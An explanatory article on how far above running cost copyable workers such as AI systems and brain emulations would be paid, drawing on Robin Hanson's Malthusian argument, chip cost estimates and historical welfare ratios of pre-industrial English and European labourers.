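# How far above running cost would copyable workers be paid?

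## What does subsistence mean for a worker that can be copied?

A copyable worker is software that anyone holding the file can duplicate with its skills intact. The term covers artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do a job, and brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as those people would. A person with a rare skill earns a high wage because few others have it, but a skill that someone can copy need not stay rare. If a second skilled worker costs almost nothing to make, competition should push pay down towards the cost of keeping each copy running. Economists call an income that covers needs such as food and shelter subsistence, and for a copyable worker the equivalent is pay that covers its running cost.

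The economist Robin Hanson made this argument for emulations, which he then called uploads and later "ems", in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He reasoned that a capable upload would keep copying itself until the wage in its trade fell nearly to the lowest that any such upload would accept. How low that wage is, and what might hold pay above it, depends first on what subsistence means for software.

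### Two kinds of copyable worker

Brain emulations do not exist. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a brain and so behaves like the original for the same reasons. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, in any species, and the largest piece of human brain imaged down to its synapses measured about one cubic millimetre. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute one of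 whose scientists co-wrote the report, still put a human emulation a few decades away.

Companies sell the work of AI systems, but no AI system earns a wage. Customers commonly pay by the token, a short fragment of text. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) models this trade with three parties. A user pays the firm that offers the AI system, the firm pays a cloud company for computing, and the two companies keep as profit whatever remains of the user's payment after the cost of computing. The AI system receives nothing and could not own the money if it did. Corporations can hold property and go to court, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes, but AI systems cannot, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes the law's moral community as still "species-bound".

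"Pay" for a copyable worker therefore means the price of an hour of its work, whoever collects the money. Hanson makes the same distinction in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an io9 interview from when he was writing a book on emulations: supply and demand determine the price of a trade but not whether the worker is a slave or a citizen. He also expected emulations to come long before human-level AI, which he thought might take two to four centuries. Instead, AI systems are already on sale and no emulation is in sight. The reasoning about wages still applies to AI, because it requires only that the worker be productive and cheap to copy.

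### How a market sets a wage

An employer's demand for labour depends on the marginal product, the extra output from one more worker. In a law office with a pile of contracts to check, for example, the first checker might take the urgent ones and add $9 an hour to the office's earnings. A second might add $5, a third $3, a fourth $1.50 and a fifth 80 cents, because each additional checker gets less urgent work. If checkers cost $3 an hour, the office would hire up to three. If they cost $1, it would hire four, because a fifth would cost more than they add.

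Demand is the total number of hours that all the offices want at each wage. Supply is the number of hours that workers offer at each wage, and the market wage is the one at which the two are equal. An office that offered less would lose its checkers to another office with work worth more than that offer, and a checker who asked for more would lose the job to someone willing to work for the market wage.

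Pay in such a market follows the value of the last worker hired. At a wage of $1, the four checkers together bring in $18.50 an hour and cost the office $4, and the office has no reason to pay them the difference. Subsistence affects wages by limiting how far the supply of workers can expand, not by changing what a worker is worth to the employer. A person who cannot live on the wage leaves the trade, and an owner whose copy does not earn the cost of its hardware eventually stops running it.

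### Three meanings of subsistence

For people, subsistence can mean the physical minimum, an income that buys just enough food, warmth and shelter to keep someone alive and fit for work. This minimum is not sharply defined, because hungry workers produce less. Hanson therefore places the subsistence limit at the point where a further cut in living standards would reduce a worker's output, and so their wage, so much that they could not afford even the lower standard.

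Subsistence can also mean the income at which a population holds steady because births equal deaths. This may be well above the physical minimum. Where people marry late or disease kills many of them, the population can stop growing while most families still eat adequately. Economists call this steady state a Malthusian equilibrium, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it strains its food supply. Suppose that bare survival costs a labourer $2 a day and that births match deaths at $3 a day. A labourer who earns $3 lives at subsistence in the demographic sense and 50% above it in the physical sense. Someone who says that peasants lived "at subsistence" could mean either.

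For a copy, subsistence means running cost, the hourly cost of the hardware rent, energy and cooling needed to keep it working. This is simpler to define than either human version of subsistence because a copy has no children to feed and no upbringing to repay. A copy also doesn't gradually weaken when money runs short, though its operator can slow it down. Hanson told io9 that running an emulation twice as fast would take about twice the hardware spending, so a copy at half speed would cost about half as much per hour and do half the work. Slowing down therefore saves money without changing the ratio of pay to cost.

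Copies may also have a counterpart to the steady-population income. Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether more lawyers like her exist. She agrees to be copied if the copy's expected wages would give it a life worth living, even after it repays a loan for its computer. Her line of copies stops growing when wages fall to the minimum for such a life. If she puts that minimum at $1.50 an hour and a copy costs $1 an hour to run, growth stops when pay is one and a half times running cost. Hanson calls this a limit of values rather than subsistence, and he expects it to fall because the uploads with the lowest minimums would make the most copies. An AI system whose owner decides whether to copy it has no such minimum of its own, so running cost is the only floor on its pay.

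### A copy that costs one dollar an hour

A numerical example makes it easier to compare the things that might raise pay. Suppose a copy runs all 8,760 hours of the year on hardware priced at $17,520. The buyer gives up the 10% a year in interest that the money could have earned elsewhere, and loses 30% of the price each year as the machine ages.

| Item | Per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, 10% of $17,520 | $1,752 | $0.20 |
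| Depreciation, 30% of $17,520 | $5,256 | $0.60 |
| Energy and cooling | $1,752 | $0.20 |
| Running cost | $8,760 | $1.00 |

The hardware therefore rents for $0.80 an hour, and the copy costs $1.00 an hour in all. The hardware's purchase price works out to $2 for each hour in a year, so each percentage point of annual interest or depreciation adds two cents to the hourly cost. The $1.00 includes an ordinary return for the machine's owner, who does as well by renting it to a copy at $0.80 an hour as by investing the money at 10%.

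The income margin is a worker's pay divided by its subsistence cost. A copy with a subsistence cost of $1 has a margin of 1, or bare subsistence, if its work sells for $1, and 1.25 if its work sells for $1.25. The margin can fall below 1 for a while, because an owner who has already bought the hardware will keep the copy working as long as its work sells for more than the 20 cents of energy it uses. But nobody replaces worn-out machines at prices below $1, so the supply of copies shrinks until pay recovers.

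Real chips cost about as much as the invented one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a research team at the company Winning Health, estimates the hourly cost of an Nvidia A800 chip bought for 120,000 yuan, or about $16,900. With the price written off over three years, the chip costs $0.64 an hour in depreciation, $0.08 in electricity and $0.06 in maintenance, or about $0.79 in total after rounding. The estimate leaves out interest, which at 10% of the purchase price a year would add $0.19 an hour and bring the total to about $0.98.

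A copy may need a small fraction of a chip or thousands of chips. The same team ran one of its medical language models on two such chips and answered 48 requests at once, at a little over three cents an hour for each stream of work. Larger models need many more chips. On the summary site for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale emulation would take one to three petabytes of memory. The chip with the most memory that they mention holds 288 gigabytes, so memory alone would require roughly 3,500 to 10,400 chips. At a dollar an hour each, those chips would cost thousands of dollars an hour to run, so hardware would have to be thousands of times cheaper than it is today for an emulation to run at one dollar an hour.

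Renting a chip costs more than owning one. Zhuang and colleagues found cloud companies charging $2.82 to $5.64 an hour for computing comparable to their 79-cent-an-hour chip. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of a question-answering system for scientists, reports that in September 2026 specialist providers listed a single H100 chip at about $2 to $3.50 an hour and the largest cloud companies at about $7 to $11. Part of the gap pays for things the 79 cents omits, such as the host server, networking, staff and idle time. The 79 cents assumes the chip is busy around the clock, and Zhuang and colleagues note that chips often are not. At 70% use, by their formula, each busy hour would cost about $1.13. Similarly, if the one-dollar copy found work for only 70% of the year, its hardware would cost $1.14 per working hour instead of $0.80.

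The rest of the gap depends on how scarce chips are. An operator who rents chips must recover the rental price, whatever the chips cost to make, so a copy's subsistence rises and falls with chip rents, much as a labourer's does with the price of bread. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus that was pulling rents down. When chips are scarce, a copy can have a small margin while the chip's owner has a large one. The one-dollar example leaves this out by assuming that the copy's hardware rents for exactly what it costs to own.

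The split of the dollar into 80 cents of hardware and 20 of energy is also an assumption. Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware, because he assumes a future kind of computer that can trade speed for lower energy use. In present data centres, energy is a smaller share of the cost. Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If owning the centre cost even 20% of its price each year, operation would be only about a tenth of the total annual cost. The split does not affect the margin, which depends on the whole dollar.

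Subsistence pay depends heavily on rest. An emulated person who works eight hours and relaxes for sixteen uses $24 of computing a day, so they have to earn $3 per working hour to pay for it. Hanson told io9 that a copy made for a single eight-hour shift, and ended afterwards, would need only a third as much hardware per hour of work. The extra $2 counts as subsistence if nobody can get the same work from copies that never rest, and as comfort if somebody can. AI systems don't need rest, and the one-dollar copy doesn't take any.

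### What a job might pay beyond the dollar

In the same interview Hanson broke the wage for each type of job into three parts:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + payoff that brings in a second competitor

The hardware cost covers both renting and running the machine, so it is the running cost. Each hour of work carries only a share of the training cost, because one copy can learn the job and every later copy inherits the skill. If training cost $1 million and 1,000 copies each worked 10,000 hours, the share would be ten cents an hour. In his 1994 essay, Hanson compares this to how software companies recover their costs. He suggests that a family of copies might sell its labour well above the cost of supplying one more hour to earn back a large initial outlay.

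The last part of the wage is the amount needed to attract a competitor. If only one mind is good at a job, it can ask for anything up to the marginal product of its work. A second mind has to prepare for the job before it can compete, and it will do so only if the expected pay makes the effort worthwhile.

Hanson's calculation describes a market in which employers pay no more than they must and nobody restricts supply. Pay can exceed the going rate for two other reasons. The first is the efficiency wage, which an employer sets above the market-clearing level because higher pay raises output or lowers costs, for example by making workers less likely to quit or slack off. The second is that someone has power over wages. A government can set a minimum wage, and Hanson agreed that such laws could force wages up, though he thought they would handicap the places that passed them and tempt businesses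 to hide copies. A copy family, meaning all the copies that descend from one original mind or model, can also limit its own numbers. In Hanson's 1994 essay, some families decide centrally how many copies to make, so as to control the price of their labour.

The one-dollar copy is then paid a dollar plus some number of cents for training, drawing in a rival, efficiency, and legal or market power. Hanson estimates the total, though not its parts, in *The Age of Em* (2016). He predicts that once emulations of a thousand people compete for jobs, and their makers have found a thousand useful small changes to such minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. For the one-dollar copy, that implies up to about 300 cents above running cost.

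## Why would copying push pay down towards running cost?

Hanson estimates that pay would settle within about a factor of four of hardware cost, which assumes that it would first fall a long way. In his 1994 essay, he uses the example of a contract lawyer to explain why it would. The same reasoning, written as an equation, gives the number of copies needed to bring pay down and roughly how long that would take.

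### The lawyer and the lender

The lawyer in Hanson's example, the upload described earlier, agrees to be copied if the copy's wages would give it a life worth living. She would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would start with only her skills and memories.

The copy doesn't need savings if a lender pays for its hardware. Suppose contract lawyers earn $5 an hour and the copy runs on the $17,520 machine from the one-dollar example. If the copy spends 70 cents an hour on energy and comforts, it has $4.30 an hour left and can repay the machine's price in under six months. Lenders would compete to make loans like that.

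Every copy can then make the same choice, so the number of lawyers grows and their pay falls until it reaches her minimum. The copying also spreads to other trades, because if engineers earn more than the lawyer's minimum plus the cost of learning engineering, lenders will fund copies of her who plan to become engineers.

Hanson accepts that most uploads might turn down such offers. Refusing does not protect their pay, because one willing upload can supply as many copies as employers will hire. Suppose there are 1,000 uploaded lawyers whose minimum acceptable pay is spread evenly from $1 to $11 an hour. Nine in ten would refuse $2. But the least demanding lawyer would probably accept about $1.01 and the next about $1.02, and copies of those two could fill every job. With only ten lawyers, the two lowest minimums would typically be about $1.90 and $2.80.

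The argument also works only if the willing families compete. Hanson specifies in a footnote that there are too many of them to conspire to keep their wages high. If the least demanding of the ten lawyers controlled how many copies of herself existed, she could keep pay just under $2.80, because nobody else would work for less. If two families were willing to work for $1.90, they would undercut each other until pay fell to $1.90.

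The owner of an AI system can copy it without anyone's consent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that one successful agent can fill many jobs at once, and warns that an agent with a much better reputation than its rivals could gain a monopoly. Copying therefore brings pay down to running cost only where someone else can offer a worker that is nearly as good.

### Why willingness to work for little would spread

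Copying can stop at either the values limit or the subsistence limit described earlier. Hanson thinks it would stop at the values limit if people's values stayed as they are, because few people who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence.

But copying changes which values are common. Take two families of equally good lawyers, one that will accept $1.20 an hour and one that wants at least $1.50. When pay drops to $1.40, the $1.20 family keeps copying and the $1.50 family stops. Even if the $1.20 family starts out a million times smaller, it catches up after 20 doublings, which takes 20 months if it doubles monthly. A group of people that doubled every 25 years while its neighbours' numbers stayed level would need 500 years to catch up in the same way. Copies also inherit their values intact, while children pick up many of theirs from people other than their parents. Hanson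 expects lenders to speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people would be most likely to repay.

Economists had already modelled this kind of selection in people. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, which Hanson cites, Hansson and Stuart (1990) study how natural selection shapes people's preferences when population size can change. They find that in equilibrium everyone has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness with the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

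This doesn't mean that everyone becomes as poor as possible, because people in the model also save for later generations. They save at what economists call the golden rule rate, which gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations (Collins 2013, *Natural selection and saving*). Hanson expects something similar of uploads. Those who copied themselves just because they liked having copies would be numerous for a while, but would then lose out to those who put their money where it earned the most, whether in new copies, new skills or leisure. The one-dollar copy's dollar therefore includes comforts that pay for themselves through better work, while selection removes spending on anything else.

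Evidence from people gives this prediction little support. Collins notes that people in developed Western countries save well below the golden rule rate, so either selection has not yet adapted people to modern life or the model leaves out something important, such as risks that hit everyone at once. Hanson believes human evolution is too slow to keep up with a changing world, so low saving doesn't refute his prediction about copies. That prediction depends on copies multiplying quickly and inheriting the original's values exactly.

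### How many copies it takes

A simple equation for total output shows how pay responds to the number of workers:

output = A × L^(1−b) × X^b

L is the number of workers, people and copies together. X stands for the useful things that copying a worker does not multiply, such as land, factories and roads. A is the level of technology, and b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on X. Competitive pay equals the marginal product, which here works out as:

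wage = (1−b) × A × (X ÷ L)^b

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses a function of this kind to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that could replace human workers in every task. If A and X stay the same, pay is proportional to L^(−b). Pay falls as the number of workers grows because each one has less land and equipment. With b = 0.5, quadrupling the number of workers halves pay.

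Suppose a lawyer's work sells for $100 an hour and a copy costs $1 an hour to run. With b = 0.5, the number of workers has to grow by a factor of 100², or 10,000, before pay falls to $1, which takes about 13.3 doublings.

| Number of workers doubles every | Pay falls from $100 to $1 in | To keep pay at $100, technology must double every |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | about 330 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | about 13 years | 2 years |
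| 1 month | about 13 months | 2 months |

The last column follows from the growth rates. If technology improves at a rate g and the number of workers grows at a rate n, pay changes at a rate of g − b × n, so it falls when n is greater than g ÷ b. For example, if technology improves by 2% a year and b is 0.5, pay falls when the number of workers grows by more than 4% a year.

More copies could also speed up technological progress, since some of them would do research. Barnett thinks this could outweigh the downward pressure on pay for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation therefore has to slow down eventually, while copying can continue as long as it is profitable.

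The result depends heavily on b, and 0.5 is only an illustration. With b = 0.25, pay would not fall to $1 until there were 100 million times as many workers. With b = 0.05, it would take 10^40 times as many, which is impossible in practice. In the short run b could be large, because copies might multiply much faster than the things they work with. Barnett's example is that doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and a slow permit process, while the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. Given enough time, copies could build railways too, and X would shrink to land, energy and other natural resources. These account for a small share of spending today, so b would be small until the economy had grown enough to make them scarce.

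The equation also shows roughly how strict a limit on copying would have to be to keep pay high. The bioethicist James Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007) that pay could stay far above the cost of creating uploads only if something prevented the vast majority of them from existing. With b = 0.5, keeping pay at $10 instead of $1 would mean allowing only one in a hundred of the workers who would exist at $1.

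### Why Malthus was wrong about people

Malthus made a similar argument about people, but over the last few centuries living standards have risen even as populations grew. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, wrote on Econlib in 2016 that for human beings the Malthusian model has been "a colossal failure for centuries".

The equation allows for this. Barnett notes that after the Industrial Revolution innovation began to outpace population growth, which means n stayed below g ÷ b. If technology improves by 2% a year, the population grows by 1.5% and b is 0.5, pay rises by about 1.2% a year and doubles in less than 60 years. People also can't multiply very fast even when they want to. The most fertile group Hanson mentions is the Hutterites, a religious community whose families averaged nine children for a century. Even if every child grew up and had nine more, with 25 years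 between generations, the community would take more than 11 years to double.

Caplan agrees that copying would remove this protection. In the same post he wrote that the Malthusian model "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. Five years earlier, in an Econlib (2011) post about a conversation with Hanson, he summarized their shared conclusion as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations make people richer. If the number of workers doubled every year while technology still improved by 2% a year, pay would fall by about 28% a year. Caplan's agreement with Hanson here is some evidence for the argument, because he rejects much of the rest of *The Age of Em*, including its forecast of economic growth.

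### Could demand keep up with the copies?

Employers find more uses for workers when workers are cheap. In the law office described earlier, for example, a fifth contract checker added only 80 cents an hour, so the office would hire one if the price of a checker fell below that. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* expects agents to take on "micro-tasks" that would not have been worth hiring a person for, such as writing a single program, and concludes that cheaper agents need not reduce total spending on labour. These extra jobs increase the number of copies at work when pay reaches running cost, but they do not raise the running cost itself.

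Demand for work would also grow with the number of copies, because someone has to make the things they need. When a reader of Caplan's longer critique on Econlib asked what emulations would produce, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. For emulations, that would be computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

The economist Philip Trammell, in a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why this could keep pay high. Suppose that doubling every input doubles output, so b is zero once copies have had time to build more equipment. An economy with twice the workers and twice the equipment then pays each worker the same as before, just as two identical countries pay the same wages as one. Lawyers' pay falls if copies crowd into contract law alone, but average pay does not have to fall if copies enter every trade and equipment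 grows as fast as the workforce.

Even so, the copy's income margin would shrink. Trammell considers a common worry that nobody will hire a person at a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He answers that if the work stays valuable, so does the electricity it requires, and power plant owners will be able to charge more for it. The same applies to a copy's hardware. Competition either brings pay down to the running cost or pushes the running cost up to meet pay, and the margin falls towards 1 either way.

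### Who gains when hardware is scarce?

Suppose a copy's work sells for $100 an hour and only 1,000 machines can run it. Nothing limits the number of copies that could use those machines, so the machines' owners can choose among them. A copy that offers $50 an hour in rent loses its place to one that offers $90. Rent rises to $99.80, which leaves 20 cents for energy. The copy still earns $100 an hour, but its subsistence cost is now also $100, so its margin is 1.

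Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a related result for an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. As computing capacity expands, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same work, which is what that computing could earn in its best alternative use.

Rents as high as $99.80 would not last if factories could make more machines. A $17,520 machine would earn about 50 times its price each year, so chip makers would expand as fast as they could, and rents would fall as the number of machines grew. In the meantime, many people would want to borrow to buy machines, which would push up interest rates.

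Interest is part of a copy's running cost. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out what a machine worker must earn for its owner to break even:

machine's pay = price of the machine × (interest rate + rate at which machine prices fall)

The fall in machine prices corresponds to depreciation in the one-dollar example. If the interest rate in the example rises from 10% to 60% a year, interest rises from 20 cents to $1.20 an hour. Depreciation and energy together still cost 80 cents, so the running cost rises from $1.00 to $2.00.

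Investors stop replacing machines that earn less than $2.00 an hour, so pay settles at that level. The copy's pay has doubled, but its margin is still 1 because the extra dollar goes to whoever paid for the machine. A copy that owned its machine would keep that dollar, but as a return on its investment, since it could earn the same by renting the machine to another copy.

Interest rates of 60% are plausible in an economy full of copies. In Hanson's growth model, an economy that can make machine workers as needed grows by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months, compared with 4.3% a year without them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expects interest rates to be about as high as growth rates. If the economy doubled every month, interest rates would be more than 800% a year, and at an unchanged hardware price the one-dollar copy would cost more than $17 an hour to run.

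In Hanson's model, hardware prices halve every two years, and if interest rates are steady, the pay of machine workers does too. The margin doesn't fall, because a copy's costs fall just as fast. It never rises above 1 in the model because new machines are available as soon as anyone wants them and all copies are equally good. A shortage of willing or trained minds would raise the margin, because the copy or its owner would then have something scarce to sell, but a shortage of hardware would not, because the hardware's owners would collect the difference.

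### How quickly could pay fall?

The times in the table assume that employers can use every new worker immediately. Hanson gives several reasons why they could not. Jobs differ, and workers learn most of what they need by watching and working with colleagues, who at first would mostly be ordinary people. An upload could read a law library very quickly, but paying for a faster mind makes little sense if everyone else in the office works at human speed. Uploads without good bodies would compete for desk jobs first, so he expects janitors to be safe for longer than programmers. A large family of copies might lack the variety of ideas that is valuable in creative trades.

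*The Age of Em* assumes a much faster pace, with the economy doubling every month. Caplan's longer critique on Econlib quotes the two estimates behind this figure. One starts from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The other estimate extends a pattern in economic history. According to IEEE Spectrum, world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15 years, which is 60 times as fast. The move from hunting to farming sped up growth about 250 times. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to roughly three weeks to three months.

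Caplan finds both estimates very weak. He argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow the growth, including zoning rules, shortages of natural resources and suitable land, and the pace of ordinary people in any task that copies do badly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate, and he wrote on Econlib that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month. He is right that the evidence for monthly doubling is thin, because a printer that makes its own parts does not make the power station that runs it, and two past jumps are a small sample.

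Slower growth in the number of copies would delay the fall in pay but not prevent it. If the number of copies grew at twice today's rate of economic growth, it would double about every seven and a half years. On the table's assumptions, pay would then take about 100 years to fall from $100 to $1.

Some bottlenecks would even bring pay down sooner. A shortage of the things copies work with, such as land or factories, makes each extra copy less useful, so a city that refused permits for factories and warehouses would help lower the price of a copy's work. A shortage of chips has the opposite effect because it keeps copies few and their work expensive, though the chips' owners collect the gain. Refusing permits for data centres would therefore help keep the price up.

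## How far above subsistence did pre-industrial workers live?

Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth could push labourers' pay towards subsistence, much as copying might push down the pay of software, though far more slowly. Many records of wages and food prices survive, so historians can estimate how close pay came to subsistence. They usually use the welfare ratio, which is a family's yearly earnings divided by the yearly cost of a fixed basket of goods. If the basket holds only what the family needs to stay alive and fit for work, the welfare ratio is the labourer's income margin.

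### Two baskets of goods

The economic historian Robert Allen designed the baskets that most of this research uses. His *Poverty Lines in History, Theory, and Current International Practice* (2013) lists what each basket provides one person for a year.

| | Respectability basket | Bare-bones basket |
|---|---|---|
| Bread or grain | 182 kg of bread | 170 kg of oats |
| Beans or peas | 34 kg | 20 kg |
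| Meat | 26 kg | 5 kg |
| Butter | 5.2 kg | 3 kg |
| Cheese | 5.2 kg | none |
| Eggs | 52 | none |
| Beer | 182 litres | none |
| Soap | 2.6 kg | 1.3 kg |
| Cloth | 5 metres | 3 metres |
| Candles | 2.6 kg | 1.3 kg |
| Lamp oil | 2.6 litres | 1.3 litres |
| Fuel (heat content) | about 1,470 kWh | about 590 kWh |
| Calories per day | 2,103 | 2,099 |

Allen drew the respectability basket from Sir Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the English poor, and he describes it as the standard that labourers in southern England aspired to. The bare-bones basket supplies as many calories from cheaper food. Allen fills it with the cheapest local grain: oats in north-western Europe, maize in northern Italy, millet in northern India and sorghum in Beijing. Cloth stands in for all clothing, and he adds 5% to the cost of either basket for rent because historians lack rent data for most places and periods.

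An earlier version of the bare-bones basket allowed a grown man only 1,940 calories a day. Allen assumed that a couple with two children ate as much as three men, which left 1,455 calories per person. Humphries (2011) objected in *The Lure of Aggregates and the Pitfalls of the Patriarchal Perspective* that this was far too little. Modern guidelines give a young man of medium build 2,650 to 3,035 calories for moderate work, and building labourers did heavy work.

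Allen accepted the point and calculated how much energy a labourer used. In eighteenth-century London, a working day lasted 11 hours, including two and a half for meals, and he assumed 250 such days a year. Digging uses 5.6 times as much energy as sleeping, and carrying wood 6.6 times. Averaged over working days and days off, the labourer needed about 3,160 calories a day. The average for men, women and children together was about 2,100, and Allen now allows that much for each of the four people in the family. A family with a ratio of 1 on this newer standard can just afford enough food for the man to do his job.

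### One ratio worked through

*Real Wages and the Family* (Schneider 2012) gives Allen's older figures for a building labourer in southern England between 1750 and 1800. He earned 8.36 grams of silver a day, and one bare-bones basket cost 0.74 grams a day. Measuring in silver lets historians compare countries with different coins.

yearly earnings = 8.36 × 250 days = 2,090 grams

family's yearly subsistence = 0.74 × 365 days × 3 baskets × 1.05 for rent = 851 grams

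welfare ratio = 2,090 ÷ 851 = about 2.45

The man's pay could therefore have covered almost two and a half times the cost of keeping his family at bare subsistence. The respectability basket cost 2.19 grams a day, about three times as much as the subsistence basket, and his pay would have covered only 83% of what his family needed at that standard.

The labourer's margin is smaller on the newer standard. Allen estimates that the extra calories add about 5% to the cost of subsistence, and buying four baskets instead of three adds a third. Together they raise the cost by 40%, so the ratio falls to about 1.75. A copy with that margin would earn $1.75 an hour if it cost $1 an hour to run. The labourer's life is the same under either standard, so ratios from different studies are comparable only after adjusting for the standard each one uses.

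### London, Italy and Asia

Allen (2013) recalculates building labourers' ratios on the newer standard in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, a reply to Humphries.

| Labourers in | 1700–1760 | Around 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 3 | 2.5 |
| Southern England outside London | 2 | 2.5 |
| Northern England | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Northern Italy | 1 | below 1 |

Labourers in Amsterdam and London lived about equally well, and in both cities a man's wage could just buy his family the respectability basket. The same was true of Florence and Vienna in the fifteenth century. By the eighteenth century, wages in Florence and Vienna bought less than half of that basket, and Allen's bare-bones ratios for them had fallen to 1 or lower. Levels in Delhi and Beijing were similar. Births, deaths and trade all helped to set these levels.

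Labourers could survive on a ratio below 1. Allen suggests that they either had no families to support or had wives and children who also earned. Life at this level was still very plain. Francisco Pelsaert, a Dutch merchant who described northern India in 1626, wrote that people there ate a little pulse mixed with rice and butter in the evening and munched parched grain during the day.

For Japan, Allen's reply cites evidence on height. Army recruits in the last decades before 1868 averaged 157 cm, compared with 163 to 164 cm for working men who emigrated from southern China. One estimate for British working-class men in the eighteenth century is 172 cm, though others are several centimetres lower. Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood, so the Japanese recruits had probably grown up on poor diets. However, height is only loosely related to income and cannot be converted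 into a welfare ratio.

Pay could differ as much between trades within one country as it did between countries. In northern England in 1770, building labourers earned only about a quarter more than people who wove worsted, a woollen cloth, on handlooms. After 1830, when machines had taken over much of the work, the weavers' pay fell to bare subsistence, and by 1840 the building labourers earned three times as much.

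Labourers who earned more than subsistence bought better food rather than more oatmeal. In the 1790s, Eden recorded that a gardener in Ealing, near London, and his wife earned £38 12s a year between them, about four times what the bare-bones standard would have cost their family of six. They spent it on wheat bread, meat, cheese, beer, tea and sugar. Getting the same calories from oatmeal would have saved them nearly £18. Allen once showed this budget as an example of subsistence to an economist friend from India, who replied that these people were very rich.

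Humphries reads the same budget as a record of hardship. The gardener's regular wage was only 11 shillings a week, and he earned the rest from piecework, some of it done after a twelve-hour day. His wife cut the children's clothes from his old ones, and he complained that he could barely pay his expenses. Both readings are fair, because the family lived well above the physical minimum but had nothing left at the end of the year. Malthus and other early economists thought labourers like him lived at subsistence, but by "subsistence" they meant something close to Allen's respectability basket.

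### How many people did a wage support?

Humphries also argues that Allen's model family is too small. She quotes the memoir of an Essex farm labourer's son, one of eleven children, six of whom survived. He recalled a winter when his father had to support eight people on fourteen pence a day. Allen answers that such families were not typical at any one time, because some children had died and others had already left home.

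Schneider tested this by simulating 20,000 families for each of two periods, using birth and death rates from the registers of 26 English parishes. In the model, births come about two and a half years apart, parents and children die at the recorded rates, and children leave home at about 16. He then calculated each family's ratio year by year on Allen's older standard. For building labourers, the median was 2.28 in 1650–1700, against Allen's 2.04, and 2.47 in 1750–1800, against Allen's 2.45. Using realistic families raises the ratio by about 12% in the earlier period and hardly changes it in the later one.

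A family's ratio could change greatly over its life, which the averages don't show. One simulated couple started marriage with a ratio of 4.24. They had nine children, up to seven at home at once, and their ratio fell to 1.28. In another family the father died after eight years of marriage, and the ratio later dropped to 0.81 because Schneider assumes that a widow earned half a man's wage. Between 1750 and 1800, farm labourers' families spent about 6% of their years below bare subsistence. The share would be larger under the newer standard.

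### How many days did people work?

Allen's method multiplies a day's wage by 250, but few records show how many days a labourer worked. In *Unreal Wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2016) instead collect 5,519 payments made between 1260 and 1850 to unskilled Englishmen outside London who were hired by the year. Most of these men received board and lodging as well as cash, and Humphries and Weisdorf value that board and lodging at the price of one respectability basket. They assume that casual labourers earned about as much in a year as men on annual contracts, since workers could switch to whichever paid better. Dividing the yearly income by the day wage then gives the number of days a casual labourer worked.

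Their ratios show how many one-adult respectability baskets a man's income could buy. A family of four needs the equivalent of 4.2 of the old bare-bones baskets, and one respectability basket cost about as much as three of those, so dividing the ratios by 1.4 makes them roughly comparable with Allen's newer ones.

| Decade | Ratio from day wages × 250 | Ratio from annual contracts | Implied days of work |
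|---|---|---|---|
| 1300–10 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 189 |
| 1400–10 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 113 |
| 1500–10 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 156 |
| 1600–10 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 184 |
| 1700–10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 272 |
| 1750–60 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 289 |
| 1840–50 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 316 |

The two methods' estimates differ most for the decades after the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348 and left the country short of workers. Day wages imply that the margin above subsistence more than doubled in a century, while annual contracts imply that it rose by less than half.

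Some evidence favours the lower figures. The historian John Hatcher pointed out that if medieval labourers had worked 250 days a year at the recorded wages, many would have been better off than the landowners who hired them. Independent estimates put the working year at as little as 165 days in medieval England and as much as 330 days in the early industrial period. At 165 days, the day-wage ratio for 1400–10 would be about 1.9.

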